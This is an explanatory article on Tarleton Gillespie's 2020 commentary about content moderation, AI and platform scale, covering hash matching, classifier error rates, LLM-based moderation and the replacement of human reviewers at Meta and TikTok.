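# Tarleton Gillespie's "Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale"

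## The commentary and the moderation problem it addressed

*Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* is an August 2020 commentary in the journal *Big Data & Society* by Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of media and communication at Microsoft Research New England. It discusses content moderation, which means detecting, judging and acting on posts or behaviour that a platform's rules or the law prohibit. A platform here is an online service, such as Facebook or YouTube, that hosts and circulates what its users post but did not produce most of it.

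People often justify automated moderation, in which software finds the content, decides on it, or both, by pointing to the size of the platforms, as if that made AI desirable or even inevitable. Gillespie answers that even if software could moderate content effectively, "it is not clear that we should" let it. This account is based on the commentary's published abstract, Gillespie's other writing, and works that quote the commentary.

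The abstract also gives the reasons why AI looks like such a good fit for moderation. The amount of data is immense, the violations never let up, and the work requires human judgment, though hardly anyone wants humans to have to do it. Gillespie's book *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) had described at length who did this work and in what conditions, and those details make the reluctance easier to understand.

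Gillespie writes about the technology industry while working for Microsoft, which runs services that need moderating, rents computing power to other platforms and built one of the best-known moderation tools. He includes Microsoft in his accounts of moderation. In the book, he mentions a lawsuit that two moderators brought against the company over post-traumatic stress. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (2020), written with Patricia Aufderheide and others, he recounts how Microsoft urged Gab, a right-wing social network and a client of the company, to take its business elsewhere, and he calls this content moderation "by other means". His affiliation still matters wherever he assesses tools that Microsoft makes.

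### Publishing first, filtering later

Most large platforms have never been able to review material before publication, as a newspaper editor does. Gillespie cites Apple as an exception. Its staff review every iPhone app before it enters the App Store, but they receive hundreds of submissions a day, while other companies receive hundreds of thousands or more. Nearly all other platforms let users post immediately and remove material afterwards, an approach he calls "publish-then-filter". Users can therefore post anything, including images of child abuse, and it stays up until a person or an automated system detects it.

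For a long time, platforms relied mostly on users to report objectionable posts. Most let people "flag" a post, and the flags form a queue of complaints. A flag carries very little information. In an example from *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (2018), a magazine excerpt from Gillespie's book, a person's "Ugh! That's terrible!" becomes a category, a subcategory and a time code. A flag also doesn't record the person's motive. In 2014 Facebook suspended hundreds of drag queens for using their stage names, after a single hostile user had reported them. The company said it had missed the pattern because it received several hundred thousand fake-name reports every week. The reports against the drag queens were accurate, because their stage names broke Facebook's rule at the time.

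Flagged posts went to a first line of reviewers. Some worked for the platform, but more often they were contractors, many in the Philippines and India, paid by outside firms or online piecework services. Facebook's instructions, which the *Guardian* published in 2017, told reviewers to delete a post, leave it up, or pass it to Facebook's own staff. Reviewers often had only seconds to choose, and companies rated them on speed as well as accuracy. To save time and protect privacy, companies usually showed them a post without the surrounding conversation or the author's identity.

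Moderators were poorly paid. The journalist Adrian Chen, who investigated the work in the Philippines in 2014, reported pay of between one and four dollars an hour. Press coverage focused on the beheadings and child abuse that moderators had to view, but Gillespie, following his colleague Mary Gray, warns against treating the job only as a source of trauma. Much more of the material was everyday racism, pornography and cruelty, and the workers typically worried about whether they would have enough work next week and whether it would cover their bills.

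Small internal policy teams at the top wrote the rules, settled the hardest cases and turned the published guidelines into instructions that a contractor could apply in a few seconds. Gillespie estimates that these teams totaled a few hundred people across the big platforms, mostly young, white and Californian, who tended to know one another and to move between the same companies. He suspects that much of what users and reporters took for hypocrisy arose because a rule changed a little each time one group restated it for the next.

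Facebook's staffing illustrates how fast moderation grew. In its first months the company relied on Harvard students as volunteers, and it made its first permanent moderation hire in late 2005, almost eighteen months after launch. By 2009, 150 of its 850 employees handled complaints one at a time from California and Dublin. Facebook then outsourced most of the front-line work. In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised to add 3,000 moderators to the existing 4,500. Facebook reached two billion active users the following month, so even with the new recruits there would have been one moderator for roughly every 270,000 users.

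### One in a million, 500 times a day

Del Harvey, who ran Twitter's trust and safety team, gave the best-known numerical statement of the problem in a March 2014 TED talk. The talk is titled *Protecting Twitter users (sometimes from themselves)* and also circulates as *The strangeness of scale at Twitter*. Gillespie opens his chapter on scale with a passage from it.

In January 2009 Twitter's users posted about two million tweets a day. Five years later they posted more than 500 million, so something that occurred in one tweet in a million occurred about 500 times a day. Harvey then asked her audience to suppose that 99.999% of tweets put nobody at risk. The remaining 0.001% would come to 5,000 tweets a day, or about 150,000 a month.

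Harvey assumed the 99.999% figure for the sake of the calculation and was not reporting how much harm Twitter had measured. A modest team could read all 5,000 posts a day, but it would first have to find them among half a billion others. This is why Gillespie regards detection as the pivotal difficulty at this volume.

Even a suspicious pattern doesn't prove abuse. Harvey described an account that sends the same message to thousands of people. It could belong to a spammer, or to a service that tells subscribers when the International Space Station is about to pass overhead. If the message includes a link, it looks like an attempt to steal passwords, but the sender might be a bystander trying to spread a video of a police officer beating a peaceful protester. Harvey said Twitter weighed hundreds of signals about how an account behaved and still made mistakes.

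A Facebook policy manager told Gillespie that, with so many reports coming in, there was "no such thing as a true edge case", only cases that came up more or less often. Gillespie takes this as a sign that scale is different from size, and his later argument relies heavily on that distinction.

### Fingerprints and predictions

Two different kinds of software entered this system, and public discussion of "AI" tends to conflate them. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) distinguish tools that match a post against known material from tools that predict which category a new post belongs to.

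Hash matching recognises copies of files that people have already judged. A program converts a file into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for it in a table of hashes made from the judged files. The hashes used in computer security would be nearly useless here, because changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different string. Moderation tools therefore favour "perceptual" hashing, which records features that people notice, such as the corners in an image or the way the frequencies of a sound change over time. Similar files get similar hashes, so a cropped or watermarked copy still matches.

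Because of this tolerance, two different files can end up with the same hash. Gorwa and colleagues describe how a malicious user might exploit that by doctoring an image so that it looks like banned material but has the hash of something innocent, such as the Coca-Cola logo. Once the doctored image is in the database, the software starts flagging the logo.

The model case is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009 and gave to other companies for free. It checks uploaded pictures against a database of known child abuse images at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit established by the US Congress. Gillespie credits the tool with real success but explains why that is hard to repeat. PhotoDNA finds only images that people have already added to the database. These images are also illegal regardless of why someone posts them. A terrorist group's video is harder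 to moderate because the same footage can be propaganda in one post and news in another, and matching hashes cannot distinguish the two uses.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft nonetheless built a shared hash database for terrorist material. Its hardest public test came in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Within hours Facebook had added hashes for about 800 versions of the video. By the company's own figures, users tried to upload it at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours. The software blocked about 1.2 million attempts, which is impressive for a machine, but some 300,000 uploads still got through.

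Platforms need a classifier for material that no one has seen before. This is a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether new content breaks a rule. To build early nudity detectors, researchers gave a program a large set of images in which people had marked the areas of skin, and the program learned which pixel colours were likely to be skin. It then searched new pictures for large unbroken patches of those colours, but made mistakes on pictures of babies, beaches and sunsets. Later models also used body shapes, texture, faces and captions, but they still learned from labels that people had supplied.

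The best nudity detector that Gillespie had come across by 2018 caught 94% of nude images and wrongly marked 5% of the others. When software marks permitted content as a violation, the mistake is called a false positive. Even a 5% rate produces many false positives on a large platform. Facebook's users were posting 300 million photos a day in 2012, according to a press report that Gillespie cites. If nearly all of those contained no nudity, a detector with this error rate would have wrongly marked about 15 million photos a day.

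Errors of that order help explain why platforms long used classifiers to find posts and left the decisions to people. In May 2016 the technology site TechCrunch reported that Facebook's software was now flagging more offensive photos than its users were. The software was adding these photos to the queue for human review, though some newspapers took the report to mean that it was deleting them.

### The setting in 2020

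By the time the commentary appeared, governments required platforms to moderate quickly. In 2016 the major platforms promised European lawmakers that they would review possible terrorist or extremist material within a day. Germany's NetzDG, a law on illegal content online, and the European Union's code of conduct on hate speech also gave companies very little time to act. Gorwa and colleagues argue that such short deadlines in effect force platforms to use automated detection, but that even well-tuned systems could make moderation more opaque and less fair.

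Companies had been promising that AI would solve the moderation problem. At hearings before the US Congress in 2018, according to the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Zuckerberg used phrases such as "AI will fix this" more than a dozen times when members pressed him on misinformation, hate speech and privacy. Some figures supported this optimism. YouTube reported that machine learning had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism, and Twitter reported a comparable 93% for accounts spreading terrorist propaganda. But these are percentages of what the companies took down, so they don't show how much the software missed or how much of what it caught should have stayed up.

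By then, researchers were trying to explain the enthusiasm itself. *Big Data & Society* ran a special theme called "The Turn to AI", and the article by Gorwa and colleagues is labelled as part of it. Gillespie's commentary addressed the same question in the same journal and year, but neither its bibliographic record nor the abstract of the theme's introduction lists it as a contribution, so whether it belonged to the theme is unconfirmed.

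In that introduction, *AI will fix this* (2021), Christian Katzenbach argues that the spread of automation in moderation owed at least as much to politics and to how people talked about AI as to any technical breakthrough. The public had come to expect platforms to take responsibility for the content they carried, and stricter liability rules gave the companies another reason to screen posts automatically.

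## Is a platform's scale a fact or a choice?

Gillespie's target is an argument that runs from the size of platforms to the need for AI. It has four steps:

1. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube are enormous.
2. People cannot review that much material.
3. Platforms have to moderate it all the same.
4. So AI must do the moderating.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the abstract of *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* contains only the first and last steps. The second and third come from the 2018 excerpt, where Gillespie states as his own view that platforms "must moderate, in some form or another" and that checking every post before publication is "practically impossible". If he still held both views in 2020, he must have disagreed with either the first step or the inference marked by "so".

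The argument that platforms must moderate and therefore need AI is weak as it stands, because a company can have a duty to moderate without having to inspect every post. A company that cannot inspect everything could look only at what users report, take in less material, leave more decisions to groups of users, or hire more people. The need for AI follows only if all of these options are ruled out, and people usually rule them out by citing the platform's size, as though nobody had any say in it.

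### How many people would it take?

The second step sounds like an unavoidable fact. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, quotes Matt Haughey in *The Impossibility Of Content Moderation Extends To The People Tasked With Doing Content Moderation*. Haughey ran the online community MetaFilter for years, and six people there went through hundreds of reported posts a day. He doubted that a company the size of Google could ever hire enough people to check everything, and asked whether it had room for ten thousand or a million of them. Users were uploading hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute, more than thousands of full-time moderators could watch.

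Thousands of moderators could not watch every video uploaded to YouTube, but a larger, finite number could. At 500 hours uploaded a minute, 30,000 people would have to be watching at any moment, which makes 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. For comparison, Meta reports a safety and security staff of 40,000, according to Lindsay Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). No company is likely to hire enough people to fill those shifts, but the obstacle is the wage bill, and a company chooses how much of its revenue to spend on moderators.

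### Where the size came from

Facebook once admitted only students at Ivy League universities, and Gillespie notes that such a narrow membership came with shared norms. The company then chose to admit everyone else. Joan Donovan, a researcher on misinformation, writes in ProMarket (2021) that social media companies "got big fast" because consumer regulation was lax, they bought competitors, and they focused on scale, which led to poor security decisions. These causes include regulators' failure to act as well as the companies' own decisions, so the companies' scale was not their choice alone.

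A platform's design also affects how much it has to moderate. In early 2019, as a reader pointed out beneath the Techdirt article, YouTube closed the comments on videos featuring minors, except on a few heavily moderated channels. This removed the need to moderate those comments, but it also stopped well-behaved users from commenting. In the same discussion, Masnick agreed that reviewing every video would be impossible for YouTube as a whole but much more reasonable for YouTube Kids, its smaller service for children.

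Even the amount of moderation a platform "has to" do can change. Blackwell recounts that in January 2025, Meta announced it would significantly reduce its automated detection of violations. Its platforms had not shrunk, so the decision, good or bad, is hard to reconcile with the idea that size makes automation inevitable.

If a platform's size results from decisions like these, the argument from scale is that a company needs AI if it wants billions of users, immediate publication and a modest payroll. That may well be true, and it gives the company a reason to automate. But the public has a reason to accept the results only if it also accepts those decisions.

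### Size, scale and scalability

A separate objection applies even if nobody chose the platform's size. It depends on the differences between size, scale and scalability, which people tend to confuse. Size is how many users and posts a platform has. Scale is the level at which a system works, where different problems and methods arise. Scalability is the ability to grow without fundamentally changing form.

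Gillespie distinguishes size from scale by quoting a passage from *The Stuff of Bits* (2017) by Paul Dourish, who studies computing and society. One cell and ten million cells differ in size, whereas a cell and a human arm exist at different scales, so counting more cells will never identify a part of the arm such as the elbow.

Gillespie applies this to online communities. Members of an early forum knew the webmaster, and the regulars knew one another, so they could argue over a hard case and change the rules afterwards. A billion users form many overlapping communities whose values often conflict, so they can't settle cases as a single community. A moderator who faces hundreds of copies of the same violation also needs a procedure more than a discussion. Moderation among acquaintances was not scalable, and the companies replaced it with methods that were. A classifier is about the most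 scalable form of moderation, since a company can run the same model on a thousand posts or a billion.

*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, a draft article by the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026), makes a similar distinction, though it doesn't cite Gillespie or build on his argument. In their terms, "scale is more" when a growing activity produces more of the same effects, and "scale is different" when new kinds of effect appear beyond some amount. Their example is vaccination. Herd immunity appears only once enough people are immune, so a population at 80% of the necessary level has not achieved 80% of herd immunity.

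Much of the moderation problem is plainly one of quantity. Harvey's one-in-a-million event stays the same kind of event as a platform grows but happens more often. McKenna and Hartzog treat copyright complaints the same way. As notices pile up, handling each one individually becomes very expensive, so platforms build automated systems such as YouTube's Content ID, which work faster but also block some legitimate uses. This is the argument from scale, and it is convincing as an explanation of why companies automate.

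A moderator in Blackwell's study described a word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Deleting it imposes an American standard, while leaving it up exposes many readers to a word they see as misogynistic. A small Australian forum wouldn't face this choice. Software can read such posts faster than people can, but reading them faster doesn't settle whose standard should apply.

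Automation may also add a problem of its own. McKenna and Hartzog cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who point out that human employers are arbitrary in different ways, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. A single widely used algorithm shuts out the same people everywhere. Similarly, a classifier shared by several platforms could block a certain kind of post on all of them.

McKenna and Hartzog use "different" more narrowly than Gillespie does. They apply it only when the activity itself has new effects, not when only the response changes. Gillespie counts the change in how moderators work as evidence that the problem is different. By the stricter test, some of his evidence shows only a difference in quantity.

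### What moderation professionals said about growth

Blackwell offers some evidence on how people in the industry see its growth. She has worked at Facebook and Twitter. In June and July 2022, she ran six online workshops with 33 people who worked on moderation or studied it, including Harvey. Each group listed obstacles to moderating well at scale and chose the most serious. Participants then mapped how moderation works and redrew the maps as if they could change anything.

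Several of them blamed growth. Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan called the problem a side effect of venture capital and its "growth at all costs" incentives. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that at Facebook anything that reduced harm also reduced engagement, which the whole company was trying to raise.

Participants also complained about platforms' global reach. They said that companies want one set of rules for everybody and so enforce only what nearly everybody agrees on, such as a ban on racial slurs. A game designer called this "lowest common denominator moderation". Harvey said that treating all the communities on a platform as one "almost inevitably leads to pain". Some participants wanted platforms built for particular purposes and groups. A product manager at Meta wondered whether the mistake was trying to make one platform "be everything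 for everyone".

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado and Matthew Katsaros, a former researcher at both Facebook and Twitter, were less sure that money would help. Fiesler said that a platform could in theory hire enough people to see every post within seconds, and pay and train them well, without resolving conflicts over values. Katsaros said that Facebook had spent billions and he didn't know whether the problem had got any better. If they are right, the shortage of reviewers is only part of the problem, and using machines to make up for it won't solve the rest.

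Blackwell chose participants for their expertise, starting with industry people she already knew. Such a sample can show how people close to the work explain its failures, but not how common those explanations are. It also can't show that growth caused the failures, since the study has no comparison group of companies that grew slowly. Blackwell also invited complaints about scale by opening with a question about obstacles "at scale". Most participants were Western, white and highly educated, and the outsourced moderators who do most of the reviewing were largely missing. However, 11 of the 17 anonymous participants were full-time employees of major technology companies at the time, so the complaints didn't come only from people who had left.

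The workshops also took place before ChatGPT's release, so the participants' comments on the limits of AI concern older classifiers. In her conclusion, Blackwell goes beyond what they said. Drawing on Alex Hanna and Tina Park, among others, she argues that companies hide the politics of growth by presenting it as a neutral technical goal.

### Would smaller platforms do better?

Masnick takes a bleaker view in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, arguing that content moderation at scale is "impossible to do well". The name plays on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems, though Masnick offers reasons rather than a formal proof. His first reason is that people whose posts a platform removes will nearly always object. The decisions are also subjective and depend on context that general rules can't capture. When he and his colleagues asked a conference of moderation specialists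 to judge eight cases, the specialists did not agree unanimously on any of them. His last reason is the volume of posts. Facebook's users were uploading 350 million photos a day, so even a system that got 99.9% right would make 350,000 mistakes daily.

Masnick accepts that the platforms are enormous but rejects the conclusion that they should give up or automate. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* (2021) applied the theorem to Facebook's own software and criticised politicians who assume that more technology will fix whatever goes wrong online.

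Masnick's reasoning suggests that shrinking platforms wouldn't by itself fix moderation. If Facebook were split into a hundred networks, each handling 3.5 million photos a day with 99.9% accuracy, they would still make 350,000 mistakes a day in total. Small groups can also disagree about moderation, as the specialists in one room did. Smaller platforms would help only if their moderators got more cases right, or if each mistake did less damage because the user could easily post somewhere else. Masnick does think that moderation "can work" in smaller communities, and Gillespie's description of the early forums suggests why, since moderators there knew the people involved. Neither compares error rates on small and large platforms, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

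Users also gain from large networks. Someone with a rare disease is more likely to find the few hundred others who have it among a billion users than among ten thousand. McKenna and Hartzog describe a point beyond which people join a platform mainly because of who else is there, which makes its size partly the users' own doing. The same effect makes it hard to leave, as people looking for a replacement for Twitter found. Each of them is better off staying where the others are, even if most would rather move together, so their staying is weak evidence that they like how the company runs the platform.

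Users gain the ability to reach one another, but they don't obviously gain from having one company judge all their posts by one set of rules. Amy Hasinoff and Nathan Schneider, for instance, would leave more decisions to smaller groups. Masnick would rather give individual users more control, but he concedes that they lack the time and inclination to keep adjusting their settings.

### Deadlines set by law

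Legislation also pushes platforms towards automation. Since 19 May 2026 the Take It Down Act, a US federal law, has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without consent. They must remove identical copies in the same period, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, and its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the potential civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. If each missed request counted as one violation, missing a hundred could cost a platform more than $5 million.

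The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) warns companies that the 48-hour deadline is short. It recommends that they detect and block such images before anyone complains, and consider which automated tools could do so.

This counts against the idea that growth alone creates the need for automation. A small platform with two moderators might find a 48-hour limit harder to meet than Meta does, especially over a weekend. Still, the duty to remove images on request is much narrower than a requirement that AI do the moderating. A person can decide whether a request is valid, and hash matching can then find identical copies. Orrick suggests searching for images that nobody has reported as a way to reduce risk.

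Legislators can also make rules depend on size. McKenna and Hartzog mention a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that singled out "dominant platforms", using thresholds such as 50 million monthly users in the United States or a billion worldwide. McKenna and Hartzog also suggest making a technology more expensive to use as its scale increases, which would give companies a reason to weigh the cost before they grow.

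### Chosen once, hard to undo

Companies chose to grow, but they may not be able to reverse that growth now. McKenna and Hartzog advise lawmakers to assume from the outset that a technology will reach a large scale, because past a certain point "there's no going back". They connect this with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, people have come to depend on it. A platform with a billion users has to deal with the reports it receives each day, and for that purpose its size is a fact. How it grew still matters when deciding who should pay for the moderation and who should answer for its mistakes.

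Platforms are also still growing, and they can still choose how to grow next. A company can hire people who read a language before it launches where that language is spoken, or hold back a new feature until it has worked out how to moderate it. Mark Handel, a researcher at Meta, told Blackwell's workshop that there were "constantly new products that we need to be supporting". A company can also withdraw a feature, as YouTube did when it closed those comments. Giving up users is much harder for a company whose investors expect growth. A journalist in the workshops who wanted each platform to commit to definite values admitted that this would mean losing some users.

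## Should moderation be automated if the technology works?

Companies that can't easily shrink still have to decide how much of their moderation to automate. In his abstract, Gillespie questions whether moderation should be automated even if the technology works. His doubt could rest on three different claims. AI may moderate badly. Its mistakes may be unfair, removing many more legitimate posts from some groups than from others. Or some judgments may belong with people even if AI would make them accurately. Progress in AI could refute the first claim without affecting the third.

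In the 2018 excerpt from his book, Gillespie thought automated detection might never overcome certain limits, because software lacks context, users change tactics to evade it, and ideas of what is offensive keep shifting. He also distinguished scattered errors from systematic ones. A detector that occasionally mistakes a baby photo for pornography inconveniences a family, but if it misidentifies black skin in ways it doesn't misidentify white skin, that is "a public problem about representation and equity".

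Gillespie wrote that moderation decisions "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be". The "cannot" is a prediction about technology, but his objection would hold even if the technology worked, because it rests on his view that these decisions are judgments of value and offence, which often have no right answer apart from the standards a particular community has argued over.

### A million pictures

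The 2018 nudity detector caught 94% of nude images and wrongly marked 5% of the others. That detector is old, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something rare. Suppose the 2018 detector checks a million images, of which 1% are nude.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |
| Not nude | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,900 | 941,100 | 1,000,000 |

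Of the 58,900 flags, 49,500 (84%) are wrong. Images without nudity outnumber nude ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce far more false flags than correct ones. If half the images were nude, only about 5% of the same detector's flags would be wrong. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the images correctly, compared with 95% for this detector.

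A more sensitive detector can be wrong more often. Twitter bought a company, Madbits, that promised to catch 99% of pornographic, violent and gory images with a 7% false positive rate. If we again assume that 1% of a million images are violations, it would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly flag 69,300 other images, so 87.5% of its flags would be wrong.

How much it matters that 84% of the flags are wrong depends on whether people check them. If people check every flag, the 2018 detector saves them from reviewing 94% of the images, though it misses 600 nude ones. If the software deletes everything it flags, it removes 49,500 images that contain no nudity. To reduce the share of wrong flags to one in ten while still catching 94% of the nude images, its makers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

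Meta now publishes its "precision", which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content Meta acted on that actually broke its rules. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 84%, because they cover completed actions under all of Meta's rules, by reviewers as well as software, while the 84% covers raw flags for nudity.

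Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives a more flattering figure, that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of everything posted. Less than 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals in three months.

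### Zuckerberg's 95%

In 2021 Zuckerberg said that AI made over 95% of Facebook's hate speech removals. Like YouTube's 98%, this is a share of removals, not a detection rate. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages. If Facebook removes all of them and AI accounts for 950, AI's share is 95%. The share is the same if Facebook removes only 100 and AI accounts for 95, but 900 messages are still up.

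The "proactive rate" in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has the same limitation. It is the share of violating posts Meta acted on that Meta found before anyone reported them, so it can rise just because users stop reporting.

To estimate what the software missed, someone has to examine posts that were left up. Meta does this to estimate "prevalence", the share of content views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can apply a written policy. These figures are shares of views after moderation, so they can't replace the assumed 1% of uploads in the calculation above.

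Prevalence is the right kind of evidence, but it depends on who labels the sample. On Instagram, the same measure appeared to rise in late 2025 because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflow. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence, so part of Facebook's improvement could come from the new measuring tool. And if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, the posts they all miss will go uncounted.

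### Giving the model the rulebook

When a platform rewrites a rule, it usually has to label new examples and retrain its classifier, whereas an LLM can read the new wording. Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive who later led trust and safety at OpenAI, has built a model for this purpose with Samidh Chakrabarti, also formerly of Facebook. In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Bernard (2025) describes Willner's presentation of the model at a Stanford conference.

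Willner and Chakrabarti trained the model, COPE, on different content policies and the decisions each policy leads to for a set of examples. The aim is for the model to follow the policy it is given and rely less on what it already associates with hate speech. It is also cheaper to run than the leading general-purpose models. A platform can change a sentence in its policy and immediately see which decisions change, instead of spending months retraining a classifier or a contractor's workforce. Willner compared the old way of writing policy to designing aircraft without a wind tunnel. He and Chakrabarti have founded a company that sells such systems. Willner listed performance in other languages and cultures among the open questions.

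At the same conference, Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University presented tests of a problem Gillespie would recognise. People who argue against a hateful statement often have to repeat it, and many platforms ban the statement but allow the rebuttal. Gligoric's team found that LLMs, including the newest commercial models of the time, confused the two in at least 15–20% of cases. False positives fell substantially when the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step before answering.

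That result weakens the claim that AI cannot moderate well, because changing the models' instructions corrected much of their failure to read context. But some context lies outside the post. Gorwa and colleagues give the example of a slur that members of the insulted group use among themselves. Neither a reviewer nor a better model can tell from the words alone whether the writer belongs to the group. The platform could supply the conversation and the writer's profile, with some loss of privacy for users.

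### Replacing the reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms over the next few years, as more advanced AI systems outperformed its existing methods. By June, LLMs had taken over half of all requests for human review, and the company planned to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

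TikTok has moved the same way. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the July cuts were in Asia and Europe. In August, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* that the closure also affected moderators. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a shift to "AI-first moderation" that dismissed workers are fighting.

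The companies have good reasons to automate moderation. In Meta's early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Speed matters a great deal, since a scam may empty someone's account before a reviewer removes it. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier coverage was limited to around 80 languages. Without AI, posts in languages that no reviewer read often went unmoderated.

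Consistency is another attraction of automation. Thousands of contractors in different countries will interpret the same rule differently, but a company can give one model a single version of it. The switch could also save Meta billions of dollars. People familiar with it told the Financial Times that the company mainly wanted the money for its AI investments, which Meta denies. Cheaper review isn't bad in itself, because a platform could spend the savings on hearing appeals properly, though it doesn't have to.

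The most humane argument for automation is that it would spare moderators from distressing work. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants AI to take over, and it's hard to see why a person should watch the same beheading repeatedly if software can recognise it. The writer Charles Arthur complains that critics are inconsistent because they object to the trauma moderation causes people, but also to the lost jobs and missing accountability when AI takes over. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, replies that both kinds of harm follow from Meta's decisions to make its platforms so large.

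A critic can consistently want software to handle beheading videos and a person to handle a dispute over political satire, so Arthur's complaint applies only to those who treat moderation as a single job. Automation doesn't remove all the exposure to disturbing images, because people still have to train the models and check the results. Moderators who are replaced no longer have to see the images, but they lose their income.

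In November Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their account that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removed posts, while users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

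These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Employees see particular failures but can't easily tell how common they are, and a test average doesn't show whether a particular group is doing well. Meta also cut some moderation teams by half or more during the same period. If an appeal goes unresolved because the team responsible for it no longer exists, the model didn't cause that failure.

### Who bears the mistakes?

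Automated moderation could lower the overall error rate while making more mistakes for a minority of users. Suppose, hypothetically, that human reviewers decide a million cases and get 5% of them wrong in every language, making 50,000 mistakes. Software could reduce the total by 13%, to 43,500, if it got 4% wrong of 900,000 cases in widely spoken languages and 7.5% wrong of 100,000 cases in less common ones. Speakers of the less common languages would then face 50% more mistakes than before. Only a breakdown of errors by language could rule this out.

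A software fault can also affect many moderation decisions at once, while a tired reviewer's mistakes are limited to one queue. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties organisation, examined these risks in a 2025 report on LLM moderation, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*. Its main author, Marlena Wisniak, told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that wrongful removals and missed abuse both disproportionately affect already marginalised groups. She expects models to do worst on protests, wars and other crises, because such events are rare in their training data. She also worries that so few companies build the underlying models, since a platform that uses one without retraining it will inherit its political biases.

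Wisniak spent about a year on the research, much of it reading computer science papers, but she says she also imagined possible harms and asked engineers whether they were plausible. Some of her warnings are therefore hypotheses. Counts of actual removals are suggestive at best. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous pace. But more people may have been reporting takedowns to the group, and the totals don't show which accounts AI took down.

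Better models can make some of these errors less unfair. Gorwa and colleagues recount that in 2017 Perspective, a Google tool for scoring comments, rated the word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" 3% toxic. At the Stanford conference, Ratnakar Pawar, an engineer at Sony PlayStation, described a remedy for a similar fault. His company's classifiers were trained on old moderation records, in which certain groups came up mostly in abuse, so they marked friendly mentions of those groups as discriminatory. Sony used an LLM to write more varied and balanced training examples. According to Bernard, false positives affecting minorities fell without a matching rise in missed abuse.

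Still, Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally, because it has to apply some definition of offence, and any definition suits some people better than others. Facebook once wrote a hate speech policy that treated all racial categories alike but left certain subgroups, such as black children, unprotected. Software that applied this policy without error would have spread the injustice faster. This part of the fairness objection is therefore about who writes the rules, and a more accurate model wouldn't resolve it.

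### What accuracy cannot settle

Before deploying a model, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). "Accurate" then means something like "agrees with Meta's experts about Meta's rules". This is a sensible test of whether software can do a contractor's job, but it can't show that the rules are good or that Meta should be the one to set them.

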